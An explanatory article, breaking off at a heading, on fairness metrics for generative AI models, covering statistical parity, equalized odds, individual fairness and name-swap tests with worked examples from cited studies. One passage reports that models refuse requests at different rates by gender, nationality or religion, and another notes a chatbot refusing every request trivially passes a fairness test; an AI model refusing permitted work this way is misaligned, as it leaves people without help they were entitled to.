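# Fairness metrics for generative AI models: similar treatment, disparate impact and output diversity

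## Why generative models need fairness measures of their own

A fairness metric is a number that measures how differently a machine-learning system treats people according to a trait such as gender, race, religion or age. Researchers developed the best-known metrics for classifiers, systems that put each case into one of a few classes, such as granting or denying a loan, or inviting or not inviting an applicant. A generative model instead produces text, images or sound in response to a prompt, and its possible outputs are practically unlimited. Examples include the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The metrics for classifiers can't be applied to generative models unchanged, as a small hiring example shows.

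### Testing a classifier

Suppose an employer has 200 applicants, 100 in each of two groups, and uses a classifier to choose whom to interview. The groups differ in the sensitive attribute, the trait by which an evaluator judges unequal treatment. The employer eventually learns which applicants were qualified.

| Group | Applicants | Qualified | Qualified and picked | Unqualified and picked | Selection rate |
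|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 16 | 16 | 32% |

A group's selection rate is the number of its members whom the classifier picks, divided by the number who applied. Statistical parity, which many papers call demographic parity, requires the same selection rate in every group. This classifier misses it by 18 percentage points. (The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for hiring, compares the same two rates as a ratio.)

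Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a criterion that reverses the verdict. They named it equalized odds. It requires that qualified people have the same chance of selection whichever group they belong to, and that unqualified people do too. Write Ŷ for the classifier's decision (1 for an interview), Y for the truth (1 for qualified) and A for the sensitive attribute. The requirement is then

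Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

When y = 1, the two sides are the groups' true positive rates, 40/50 and 16/20, both 80%. When y = 0, they are the false positive rates, 10/50 and 16/80, both 20%. The classifier therefore passes. Its selection rates differ only because half of group 1 counted as qualified, compared with a fifth of group 2.

Hardt and his co-authors raise two objections to statistical parity, both of which they trace to earlier work. First, an employer can satisfy it while choosing carelessly in one group. If the classifier kept its choices in group 1 but picked 50 members of group 2 at random, both selection rates would be 50%, yet a qualified person would have an 80% chance of selection in group 1 and a 50% chance in group 2. Second, statistical parity rules out the perfect classifier, because selecting exactly the 50 and the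 20 qualified applicants gives unequal rates, whereas equalized odds always allows that classifier. But equalized odds relies on the "qualified" column, so it carries over any prejudice in the employer's idea of who is qualified.

Statistical parity requires only each applicant's group and the decision, and equalized odds also requires the true outcome. Neither test uses the contents of the application. This makes both easy to run on a classifier, but a generative model rarely provides even this information.

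### A distribution over outputs

For a prompt c, a generative model defines a probability distribution Q(x | c) over possible outputs x, and each run draws one output from it. An evaluator sees only these outputs, not the probabilities.

Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026), in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, describe the training of such a model as an attempt to bring Q close to a target distribution P, the one that the model should imitate. They also split the distribution by group. If every output shows a member of exactly one group, then

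Q = π₁Q₁ + π₂Q₂ + …,

where π₁ is the share of outputs that show group 1 and Q₁ is the distribution of outputs within that group. For the prompt "a portrait of a chief executive", the share for women might be 0.2. The distribution within the group covers everything else about the portraits of women: their ages and clothes, and how many of the faces come out distorted.

Statistical parity compares the rates of a decision across groups, as in the hiring table. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study of its own models, notes that most chats contain no such decision. A chatbot that drafts a cover letter, for example, doesn't accept or reject anyone. A weak letter may keep someone from getting a job, but the link is loose. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) counts this unclear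 connection between generated content and anyone's gain or loss among the basic obstacles to measurement.

A language model can be used as a classifier by having it answer yes or no to each résumé, and the old tests then apply unchanged. Much of the research has done something like this. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that no general-purpose model can be fair in the strict sense used for classifiers. They also object to testing language models this way, because developers don't build or advertise them mainly as substitutes for such narrow systems. Eloundou and her co-authors add that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

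Equalized odds has a different problem, which is that some prompts have no correct answer. Where a prompt has one, as with a sum or a question about tax law, an evaluator can still compare error rates between groups. A request for a portrait of a chief executive has none, because a picture of a woman and a picture of a man both satisfy it, so there is no Y to condition on. The evaluator has to judge the whole set of portraits instead, and decide whether half should show women or whether the share should match that of real chief executives, and in which country. Anthis and co-authors treat this question as open. The answer also varies between prompts. In February 2024 Google's Gemini drew public criticism for varying the race and gender of soldiers and political figures in American and European historical scenes where almost all of them had been men of European descent. The evaluator therefore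 has to choose a reference distribution, the group shares with which to compare the outputs, and may need a different one for different prompts.

Generative models also lack a pool of applicants. If a model produces 100 portraits, 80 of men and 20 of women, the 20% is women's share of all the pictures. A selection rate would be the share of female applicants who were chosen, but no women applied. An employer can also raise both groups' selection rates at once by interviewing more people, whereas shares of output add up to 100%, so one group's share can grow only if another's shrinks. Anthis and colleagues find the same gap in the training data of language models used to judge people. The text is not a database with one row per person, and it provides no identifiable population on which to check the model. They also observe that many generated images correspond to no real individual, and some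 to no clear race or ethnicity, so even the group label may be missing until a person or another program assigns one.

Finally, the output changes from run to run. Eloundou's team give the example of a request for projects in "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT sometimes answered with one and sometimes with the other, and the proportion of each varied with the user's name. Comparing a single answer to a man with a single answer to a woman would not have shown whether the name made a difference.

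This is why so many of the measures concern sets of outputs. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes harm in a single output, such as a slur, from distributional harm, which shows only in the aggregate. For example, the sentence "he was a doctor" is harmless on its own, but a model that makes nearly every doctor a man may cause harm. Of the 17 benchmarks the paper sorted, only four tested for harm in single outputs.

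Sampling adds its own error. If the true share of women in the portraits is 20%, a sample of 100 will typically miss it by about four percentage points. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model. They counted how often its texts about people contained stereotyped keywords for each of four combinations of gender and religion, and took the highest rate. With identical prompts and five random seeds, that rate ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%, so an audit with a limit of 11% could have passed or failed the model depending on the seed.

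### Whose treatment is at issue

In the hiring example, the person at risk is the applicant. A generative model can affect several people at once, as Eloundou and her co-authors illustrate with a reference letter. Lakisha, the user, asks a chatbot to help her recommend Emily for a job at Harvard. Emily is the subject, the person the model writes about or judges. The letter also affects Harvard and, in a small way, how people picture women in academic life. If Lakisha had asked for a short story about a professor, the professor would be a depicted person instead of a subject, meaning someone who appears in the output and need not exist.

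Eloundou and colleagues use the term first-person fairness for fairness towards the user, and third-person fairness for fairness towards people whom a system ranks or assesses. Earlier research focused on third-person fairness, although the user is the only party present in every chat. In the 2022 review by Rauh and colleagues, 14 of the 17 benchmarks could detect harm to people mentioned in a text, while the other three covered only harm to its readers or apparent authors. A model acts as an apparent author when, for instance, it completes someone's email and its words are attributed to that person.

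The evaluator's method depends on whose group is being tested. For a user or a subject, the evaluator can write the group into the prompt, for example by changing the name from Lakisha to Emily, and then compare the two distributions of answers. When the prompt doesn't specify the group of the people depicted, there is only one distribution, so the evaluator has to identify the group in each output and count how often each appears. Outside such an experiment, users' groups are harder to know because chat users seldom state their race or age, though Truong and colleagues point out that vocabulary, literacy or the type of question can reveal these traits.

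Unfair depictions of people who do not exist can harm real people who belong to the same group. Rauh and co-authors note that a stereotype can hurt these people even if they never read the text that contains it, because other people do.

### Three kinds of harm

The standard division of harms, into allocative and representational, dates from 2017. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) adopted it in *Language (Technology) is Power*, their survey of 146 papers on bias in language technology. An allocative harm (they write "allocational") occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups. A representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise its existence.

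The hiring table measures allocative harm, which early research on language models mostly neglected. Thirty of the 146 papers gave it as a reason for their work, but only four offered a way to measure or reduce it. The rest tended to measure something more accessible, such as stereotyped associations between words, and speculate about the effect on hiring. In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) use four case studies to argue that this gap between tests and consequences matters in practice, because a generative system can pass the usual bias tests and still discriminate once in use.

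Representational harm must be defined more closely before anyone can count it. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) distinguish three forms. Stereotyping presents the members of a group as alike, as different from other people, and as true members because of some characteristic; their example is the claim that gay men are not very masculine. Demeaning sets a group apart to lower its status, without presenting the characteristic as what makes someone a true member, as when a text calls bisexual people "messed up". Erasure hides real differences, for example by denying that bisexuality exists.

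By this definition, a stereotype can be flattering. A program that scores texts as positive or negative in tone would not flag the "model minority" myth, which credits an ethnic group with diligence and success. Erasure is harder still to detect, because the evidence is often something missing from the output. A thousand stories about families might never include two mothers, without any single story being at fault.

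The third kind is a harm of access, in which the model refuses or deflects requests more often for some groups than for others. Vladimirova and colleagues cite evidence that both the rate and the manner of refusals vary with gender, nationality, religion and sexual orientation. Many audits discard refusals as missing data and so cannot detect this harm. Because a refusal is a yes-or-no outcome, statistical parity applies to it much as it does to interviews. In Vladimirova and colleagues' own test of Qwen, the highest refusal rate for any group was only 0.125%, so the harm lay in what the model wrote.

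These kinds of harm overlap. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) classifies worse performance for some groups as a representational harm, while Rauh and co-authors put it in a separate category, capability fairness. According to the same survey, representational harms can lead to allocative ones. For example, a reference letter that praises Emily's warmth but omits her research stereotypes her and may also lose her the job.

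### What the measures compare

No single number covers all of this, so researchers have built measures around four questions. Does the model treat similar people alike, so that prompts differing only in something irrelevant to the task lead to similar distributions of outputs? Do groups appear in the outputs at comparable rates, or fare comparably when the model judges them? Are the outputs varied, or do most of them fall into a few categories? Does the model generate each group equally well? Vérine and colleagues prove that a model can produce every group in exactly the right proportion and still render one of them much worse than the others.

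## Similar people, similar outputs: individual fairness for generated text

Individual fairness requires a system to treat two people similarly when they are similar for the task at hand. It applies to algorithms the maxim, usually traced to Aristotle, that like cases should be treated alike. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gave the maxim a mathematical form, intended for classifiers such as a program that decides which credit card to advertise to whom. Its condition compares probability distributions, and a generative model produces one for every prompt, so the condition applies to text more easily than the tests in the hiring example do.

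### The condition

A system C is individually fair if, for every pair of people u and v,

D(C(u), C(v)) ≤ d(u, v).

C(u) is the probability distribution over outcomes that the system gives to person u. On the left, D measures the distance between two people's distributions. On the right, the similarity metric d measures the distance between the two people, which is close to 0 if the system should treat them alike and close to 1 if they have little in common for this task. The difference in treatment must therefore be no larger than the difference between the people. This is called a Lipschitz condition.

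The philosopher Will Fleisher gives an example from college admissions in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021). Two applicants from the same school have similar grades and test scores, but one comes from a less wealthy family. If wealth is irrelevant to admission, the distance between them is small, say 0.01. A program gives the richer applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the poorer one 0.7. Their chances differ by 0.2, which is more than the distance between them, so the program fails the test of individual fairness.

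With more than two outcomes, D needs a formula. Dwork and her co-authors first consider total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability over all outcomes a and halves the sum:

D(P, Q) = ½ Σₐ |P(a) − Q(a)|.

Suppose two students each make the earlier request for projects in "ECE", and for each of them the chatbot answers about engineering with probability 0.7 and about early childhood education with probability 0.3. The distributions are identical, so D is 0 and the model passes under any metric. The students will still get answers on different subjects 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), purely by chance, so a fair model can give similar people different texts. If the second student's probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45, D would be 0.15, and the model would pass only if the distance between the students under the metric were at least 0.15.

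Total variation is a poor guide to rare events. Suppose a model insults one user in 1 of every 1,000 chats and a similar user in 1 of every 100,000. D is then about 0.001, small enough to pass under almost any metric, although the first user's risk is a hundred times higher. Dwork and colleagues also propose a distance based on ratios, defined as the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two probabilities of any one outcome. Here it is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. The drawback for an evaluator is that estimating a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes several hundred thousand chats.

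Total variation is also hard to estimate directly from full texts. If a chatbot writes 100 cover letters for each of two people, probably no two of the 200 will match word for word, so the estimate would be 1, the maximum, even for a perfectly fair model. Evaluators therefore reduce each text to a category or a score. Dwork and her co-authors point out that if a system satisfies the fairness condition, any further processing that uses only its outputs also satisfies it. So if an employer grades the letters using only their text, and the grades for the two people differ by more than the metric allows, the model has failed the condition. Equal grades don't prove that it passed, because the letters may differ in ways that the grades ignore.

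### A version for text

Yeo and Chen (2020), in *Defining and Evaluating Fair Natural Language Generation*, built such a score into the definition. They replaced the two people with two prompts, and wrote b for a function that gives each output a bias score between 0 and 1. A language model C is fair, in their sense, if for every pair of prompts

|E[b(C(u))] − E[b(C(v))]| ≤ d(u, v),

where E stands for the average over many outputs. Their condition is easier to test than the original and also easier to pass. A model that gave women a mixture of strongly "male" and strongly "female" jobs, and gave men only neutral ones, could have the same average for both.

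Yeo and Chen tried it on OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's XLNet, two 2019 models that newer ones have long surpassed. They used eight sentence openings, four about women and four about men, such as "The woman works as" and "He has a job as". Each model completed each opening 25 times, and the researchers identified the job in every completion.

They scored the jobs with word2vec, a program that represents each word by a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that words with similar uses lie close together. Pairs such as "he" and "she" are used to find a direction in which male and female words differ. A job's score is its position along that direction, and positive scores lean female. The jobs GPT-2 generated averaged 0.0957 for the female openings and 0.0092, close to neutral, for the male ones. The women's jobs included "housekeeper" and "prostitute".

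These scores can range from −1 to 1, but the definition requires scores from 0 to 1. Adding 1 to each score and halving the result puts it on the right scale, which also halves every gap. GPT-2's gap becomes (0.0957 − 0.0092) / 2, or about 0.043. Yeo and Chen argued that the paired openings were similar but gave no number for the distance between them, so the table uses two assumed values.

| Model and embedding | Female average | Male average | Gap on the 0-to-1 scale | If d = 0.05 | If d = 0.02 |
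|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, original | 0.0957 | 0.0092 | 0.043 | passes | fails |
| XLNet, original | 0.0987 | −0.0051 | 0.052 | fails | fails |
| GPT-2, debiased | 0.0401 | 0.0183 | 0.011 | passes | passes |
| XLNet, debiased | 0.0426 | 0.0180 | 0.012 | passes | passes |

GPT-2's verdict in the first row depends entirely on the distance, and nothing in the model's output determines whether 0.05 or 0.02 is right.

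The lower two rows show that the result also depends on the score. Word2vec learned stereotypes from its training texts, so it places "maid" on the female side along with "congresswoman", which is female by definition. Yeo and Chen repeated the scoring with a debiased version, meant to keep gender only where it is part of a word's definition. With this version, both models pass at either distance. But because it no longer counts "maid" as female, the score misses much of what the test was supposed to catch, so these passes are weak evidence that the models are fair.

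Averages also hide differences between individual pairs, and the definition must hold for every pair. For "The woman has a job as" and "The man has a job as", GPT-2's gap on the original embedding is 0.0625, which fails even at a distance of 0.05, so GPT-2 strictly fails at both distances. For "She has a job as" and "He has a job as", the gap is only 0.017. With only 25 completions per opening, though, some of the variation between pairs may be chance.

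### Where the distance comes from

Dwork and colleagues wanted the similarity metric to be public and open to revision, and expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. They considered it one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Some fields already have a candidate, such as the credit score in lending. Prompts have no comparable measure, so researchers have used word overlap, embeddings and human judgement.

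The simplest measure is word overlap. The Jaccard distance is 1 minus the number of words two texts share, divided by the number of different words across both. "The woman works as" and "The man works as" share three of five words, so their distance is 0.4, and GPT-2's gap of 0.049 for this pair passes easily. If two résumés have 400 different words each and differ only in that one has "woman" where the other has "man", their distance is 2/401, or 0.005. The test therefore allows eighty times as much difference in output for the short prompt as for the long one, although the change of gender is the same. Word overlap also ignores meaning. As Yeo and Chen point out, replacing "woman" with "potato" changes just as many words as replacing it with "man".

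Embeddings of whole sentences capture meaning better. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. But embedding models learn from human writing, just as word2vec did, and may place two prompts far apart because of a stereotype. The metric would then permit the difference in treatment that the stereotype produces. An off-the-shelf embedding also gives two people the same distance for every task, although age matters for a pension plan and not for proofreading.

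That leaves asking people. Few could say whether two applicants are 0.02 or 0.05 apart, but many could say which of two applicants is more like a third. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, show how to turn such answers into a metric. An expert sees person i and decides whether j or k is more similar. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, gives the probability of each answer:

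Pr(k is closer) = exp(d²(i, j)) / [exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k))].

If both distances are equal, the expert picks k half the time. If the squared distances are 2 for j and 1 for k, the expert picks k 73% of the time. Experts may therefore make mistakes, as long as they make fewer when the difference is clear. An earlier method by Christina Ilvento (2020) needed error-free comparisons and a few numerical distances.

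The algorithm represents each person as a list of numerical features and learns a table of weights that determines how much each feature, or combination of features, adds to the distance. A weight of zero for family wealth would make wealth irrelevant. The algorithm makes a rough estimate of the weights from the answers, then improves it step by step until the weights make those answers as probable as possible. Olson and her colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true weights as the number of people and steps grows.

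They invented the true weights and simulated the experts for their experiments. They then trained classifiers to be fair under the estimated metric, and measured how much worse each classifier did when they made changes to a person's features that were small under the metric. On employment, credit card and diabetes data, the results under the true and estimated metrics differed by less than half a percent. The method has not been tested with real judges, and it needs many answers. The simulation used about half of all possible questions, which is more than 800,000 for its artificial data set of 120 people. The features were numbers in a table, so anyone applying the method to prompts would first have to convert the text into features.

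### Two attempts with language models

In *Individual Fairness in Generative Text Models*, a master's thesis at Trinity College Dublin, Whelan (2024) measured the distance between prompts instead of assuming they were similar. Earlier tests had treated "I am a proud white man" and "I am a proud black man" as similar because they differ in one word. Whelan doubted that they were, since their historical meanings differ.

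The prompts came from HolisticBias, a collection of sentences about people. Whelan combined four templates ("I love …", "I hate …", "I'm …" and "I'm proud to be …") with 620 descriptions, such as "young" or "Muslim", and three nouns, making 7,440 prompts. GPT-2 and BlenderBot, a chatbot, answered each prompt once. After taking the median over the three nouns, Whelan compared all 191,890 pairs of descriptions within each template. A pair counted as a violation if the answers were further apart than the prompts. Distance was the difference in either positive sentiment or perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For comparison, Whelan ran a version that ignored the prompts and set a limit on the distance between answers.

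Taking the prompts into account considerably changed the results for individual descriptions. For BlenderBot and "I'm proud to be …", with perplexity as the distance, the racial and ethnic terms with the fewest violations changed from "African-American", "South Asian" and "Black" to "Caucasian", "Latine" and "BIPOC" (Black, Indigenous and people of colour). The sentiment results shifted so much that Whelan questioned whether sentiment was a suitable measure.

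Perplexity is hardly better, because two sentences about entirely different things can have the same perplexity and therefore a distance of zero. Whelan also calculated it with the model under test, so if that model assigned higher perplexity to sentences about some group, the test would allow its answers to them to differ more. Leading chatbots consistently answered the white and black versions in a different tone, which Whelan took as a reason to doubt that the prompts were alike and so to measure them. But a biased model would also produce a consistent difference in tone. Finally, the test uses one answer per prompt, so it compares single draws instead of the distributions the condition requires.

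*Metric-Fair Prompting* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) included the individual fairness condition in the model's instructions. The study used 1,273 multiple-choice questions from a US medical exam benchmark. An embedding program found each question's nearest neighbour, and Qwen3-14B, an open language model, received the two together. The prompt told it to pick out the decisive clinical facts, score every option, and give similar scores to similar cases. In one pair, two women aged 43 and 48 had the same liver damage after an operation under general anaesthetic, and the model correctly identified the anaesthetic as the cause in both. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 68% when the model received one question at a time.

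None of this tests open-ended generation, because every answer is a letter from A to E. It doesn't test fairness either, because Wang and colleagues report only accuracy and never check whether similar questions received similar scores or whether any group of patients fared worse. Even the gain in accuracy is hard to attribute to the fairness instruction, because the new prompt also required more structured reasoning and included a related case, and questions with conflicting answers got a second review.

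### A model that always says the same thing

A chatbot that gives everyone the same reply, or refuses every request, satisfies the condition because D is always 0. Dwork and colleagues pointed this out for classifiers, and Yeo and Chen did so for text. Their remedy is to choose the most useful system among those that satisfy the condition. When the numbers of people and outcomes are finite, a standard method called linear programming finds the optimum. But the possible texts are practically unlimited, so nobody can list them, and an outside auditor cannot influence the design anyway. The auditor therefore needs a separate measure of how useful the answers are.

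Usefulness also depends on whose interests count. Dwork and her co-authors allow the company that uses the classifier to define usefulness. Fleisher imagines a college that rejects every applicant, and a court system that raises everyone's estimated risk of reoffending by the same amount for no reason. Both treat similar people similarly, but a capable applicant or a low-risk defendant could rightly complain of unfairness. Similar treatment is therefore at most a necessary condition for fairness.

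One reply is that these people suffer a different wrong, perhaps an injustice, because nobody else got better treatment. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues would give this some support, since they argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that fairness notions should rest on comparisons between people. Fleisher answers that fairness often means treatment one can justify to the person concerned, and that nobody would correct a rejected applicant for using the word "unfair". Whichever way one uses the word, meeting a definition that permits such decisions can't be enough to make a system acceptable, so a passing result means little without evidence that the model's answers are any good.

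The same answer can also help one person and not another. In *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026) point out that two users with the same history may get the same list from a recommender system, which suggests films or music, and only one may like it. Their measure therefore takes the difference in how well the recommendations serve each user and multiplies it by the users' similarity. If the lists score 0.8 and 0.3 for two users with a similarity of 0.9, the pair adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the unfairness total. A chatbot evaluator could do the same with ratings of helpfulness, although deciding who counts as similar would be just as hard.

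### Prejudice in the metric

A metric learned from human judges can contain the prejudice it should help detect, as Fleisher objects. Averaging over many judgements cancels random errors but not a bias that most judges share, although defenders of these methods expect individual errors to cancel out. Some psychologists doubt that such biases are unconscious, but Fleisher replies that conscious biases that people hide would do the same damage.

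The objection applies directly to the Bradley-Terry method. Olson and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the metric behind the judges' answers even when judges make random mistakes. But if the judges consistently see Black and white applicants with equal qualifications as further apart than two white applicants, the algorithm will recover that metric, and more answers will only make the estimate more precise. Fleisher recommends pairing individual fairness with group measures such as statistical parity, which can reveal a bias that shows only in the aggregate. The two kinds of measure can conflict, but one can still serve as a check on the other.

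Fleisher also raises the difficulty that some values have no common scale, which no amount of data would change. A person may be unable to rank two options and still be unable to after one of them improves slightly, whereas a slight improvement should break a tie. If values of this kind determine how similar two people are, no single number can represent the distance between them.

### Is the maxim empty?

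The legal scholar Peter Westen made a more radical objection in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982). He argued that "treat likes alike" means nothing until someone decides which people and which treatments are alike. That decision has to come from other values, and those values already determine how people should be treated, so the maxim adds only confusion. Westen concluded that lawyers should stop talking about equality altogether.

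Fleisher finds the same problem in the similarity metric and illustrates it with two universities. One uses a program that has learned from the admissions committee's past decisions to prefer white applicants. Its choices predict success well because racism at the university and in the job market holds Black students back. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores because they have had less access to preparation, so a Black applicant with 1250 counts as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Each university can define a metric under which it satisfies individual fairness. Distinguishing between them requires a moral judgement about the use of race, which the individual fairness condition doesn't provide.

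In his reply to Westen, *In Defense of Equality* (1983), Erwin Chemerinsky accepts that equality is insufficient by itself but denies that this makes it meaningless. He argues that without the concept of equality, we would not know that treating people differently matters at all. The formal condition supports this more modest claim. Once an evaluator has fixed the metric, the condition has definite consequences, as when GPT-2 failed at a distance of 0.02. The evaluator must also state the moral judgement in a form that others can inspect and dispute, which is why Dwork and her co-authors wanted the metric to be public. But the condition can't supply a view of relevant similarity to an evaluator who lacks one.

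Most evaluations of language models do not need a full metric because they compare only pairs of prompts that differ in a detail that should be irrelevant to the task, such as a name. In effect, they set the distance between the paired prompts to zero, so the two distributions of answers have to match.

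## Changing only the name: tests that compare paired prompts

In a name-swap test, an evaluator writes two versions of a prompt that differ only in a name or some other cue to identity, runs each version many times, and compares the two sets of answers. Economists have long tested employers the same way, by sending identical résumés under different names.

If Ashley and Anthony send the same request, the evaluator sets the distance between them to zero, so individual fairness requires each possible answer to be equally likely for both. Setting the distance to zero still involves a moral judgement that the name is irrelevant to the request. Few people would dispute that judgement when someone wants help debugging code, but it is less obvious when someone describes a medical symptom.

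### Changing the name or changing the person

Researchers often call these tests "counterfactual", a word that also has a stricter, causal meaning. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, called a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Someone born into a different group might have had a different education, job or address, so the comparison has to include whatever the sensitive attribute would have caused. In symbols, a prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

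Pr(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every other value a′ of the attribute. A is the sensitive attribute, X is everything else on record about the person, and U stands for background factors, such as temperament, that nothing else in the model causes. The subscript A←a′ means "if A had been a′". To calculate the right-hand side, one infers U from the record, changes A, and works out what would have followed.

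Kusner and his co-authors illustrate the definition with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. Using invented numbers, let a driver's preference for red be R = U + A, where U is aggressiveness and A is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else. A driver with A = 1 and R = 3 has U = 2. If the same driver were not in the group, R would be 2. The table compares two ways of setting the price.

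| Price in dollars | Actual driver (A = 1, R = 3) | Only the race entry changed (A = 0, R = 3) | Causal counterfactual (A = 0, R = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × R | 300 | 300 | 200 |
| 100 × (R − A) | 200 | 300 | 200 |

Pricing by colour alone passes a swap test because race is not in the formula, but it fails the causal test because it charges this driver $100 for belonging to the group. The formula that subtracts A passes the causal test but fails the swap test. Kusner and colleagues conclude that leaving race out of a formula can introduce unfairness into an otherwise fair world.

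The causal test requires a model of how the attribute affects a person's life, and people can reasonably disagree about that model. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant. Prejudice affects women's job opportunities, so a male applicant's female counterpart would probably not have the same income. How different it would be depends on the causal model. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that an evaluator must first decide which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one close to the actual world.

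For a chatbot, the model would have to predict what the user would have typed. Suppose a woman asks for career advice after ten years of part-time work. If she were a man, she might have worked full time and asked about something else. A name-swap test ignores this and replays her request under a man's name. The evaluator controls the name completely, so any systematic difference in the answers must come from the name, with no assumptions about how gender affects careers. But the test detects only the effect of the name. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that people in different groups write in different styles and about different topics, and that swapping names cannot reveal bias related to these differences. If a chatbot gave worse answers to everyone who wrote in a particular dialect, its answers would be equally bad under either name.

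### Replaying real chats

The OpenAI study of first-person fairness is the largest test of this type. It uses names because they are perhaps the most common clue a chatbot has to a user's group. ChatGPT can store facts about its users, most commonly their names. At the time of the study, it had access to the name in about 15% of a user's chats.

The researchers took the first message from many real chats and generated new answers to each, with a stored name chosen at random from a list of names typical of one group. They covered two genders and four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white) and tested six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. To see where bias was concentrated, they had a language model sort the prompts into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter, within nine domains, such as employment, education and travel. These tasks account for only about a third of prompts.

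GPT-4o judged the pairs of answers because there were hundreds of thousands of them, too many for any team to read, and most of the chats were private. For gender, it received the user's request and two answers, one generated for a woman's name and one for a man's. It then judged whether giving answer 1 to a woman and answer 2 to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would.

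The researchers did not tell the judge which answer belonged to which group. When they had included that information, the judge called almost any difference a harmful stereotype, however trivial. It often did so again after they switched the labels, although the same difference can hardly be a stereotype in both directions. Hiding the groups largely solved this. The researchers also had the judge rate every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because a language model may favour whichever answer comes first.

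### From pairs to a score

For a prompt x and two groups A and B, the score is

h(x, A, B) = Pr(stereotyped pair) − Pr(reverse pair).

In a stereotyped pair, each group receives the answer that fits its stereotype, and in a reverse pair the answers are swapped. The overall score H(A, B) is the average of h over all prompts, weighted by how often users send them.

In the study's example, when asked for "ECE" projects, ChatGPT suggested early childhood education to Ashley 48% of the time and electrical and computer engineering 52% of the time. For Anthony, the figures were 5% and 95%. The answers are independent draws, so the probability of each pair is the product of the two answers' probabilities.

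| Answer to Ashley | Answer to Anthony | Probability | Kind of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Engineering | 0.48 × 0.95 = 0.456 | stereotyped |
| Engineering | Education | 0.52 × 0.05 = 0.026 | reverse |
| Education | Education | 0.48 × 0.05 = 0.024 | neither |
| Engineering | Engineering | 0.52 × 0.95 = 0.494 | neither |

If the judge regards every mixed pair as a stereotype in one direction or the other, the score is 0.456 − 0.026 = 0.43, which is also the difference between 48% and 5%. With only two possible answers, the score always equals the gap between the groups' rates, so its absolute value is the total variation distance between the two distributions. A negative score means that the model tends to go against the stereotype, for instance by suggesting nursing to Steve more often than to Nancy.

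Without the subtraction, chance would look like bias. Suppose the model ignored names and answered education half the time and engineering the other half. In a quarter of all pairs, the woman would get education and the man engineering, so a simple count would put the bias at 25%. Another quarter would be the reverse, and subtracting them gives a score of zero. The subtraction also removes some of the judge's errors. A judge who doesn't know the groups but sees stereotypes in meaningless differences should err about equally often in both directions, so these errors tend to cancel.

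### What OpenAI found

For GPT-4o mini, which was in wide use at the time, the average gender score was a fraction of 1% in every domain. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, had the highest scores. Open-ended writing tasks showed the most bias, with stories at the top. Rap songs, business plans and career advice were also among the more biased tasks. The results for individual tasks appear only in a chart, whose scale runs to 2%. Stories probably come first because a request for a story leaves nearly everything to the model. One difference, which not everyone would call harmful, was that women's names led to female main characters more often, and men's names to male ones.

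Eloundou and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning after the initial training greatly reduced the bias. In this stage, developers reward the model's better answers. A low bias score may therefore reflect this later training more than the text the model first learned from. If so, a developer who skipped this stage could get a much worse result from similar data.

GPT-4o rated the quality of GPT-4o mini's answers to 100,000 chats on nine criteria, including accuracy, clarity and politeness, and the ratings showed no statistically significant difference by gender or race. This makes a large average gap unlikely, at least by GPT-4o's standards. But a list of classroom activities can be accurate, clear and polite and still be useless to an engineering student called Ashley, so ratings like these may miss the most harmful part of the ECE example.

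The researchers also had GPT-4o look for differences that they had not specified in advance. It compared batches of answers, proposed features on which they differed, merged duplicates, and labelled every pair for the remaining features. The researchers kept only the statistically significant differences. The answer for a woman's name had the simpler explanations in 53% of comparisons. No difference would be 50%, and no user could notice a gap that small. The finding is tentative because people's ratings of features such as simple language agreed only weakly with GPT-4o's.

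### How well the judge matches people

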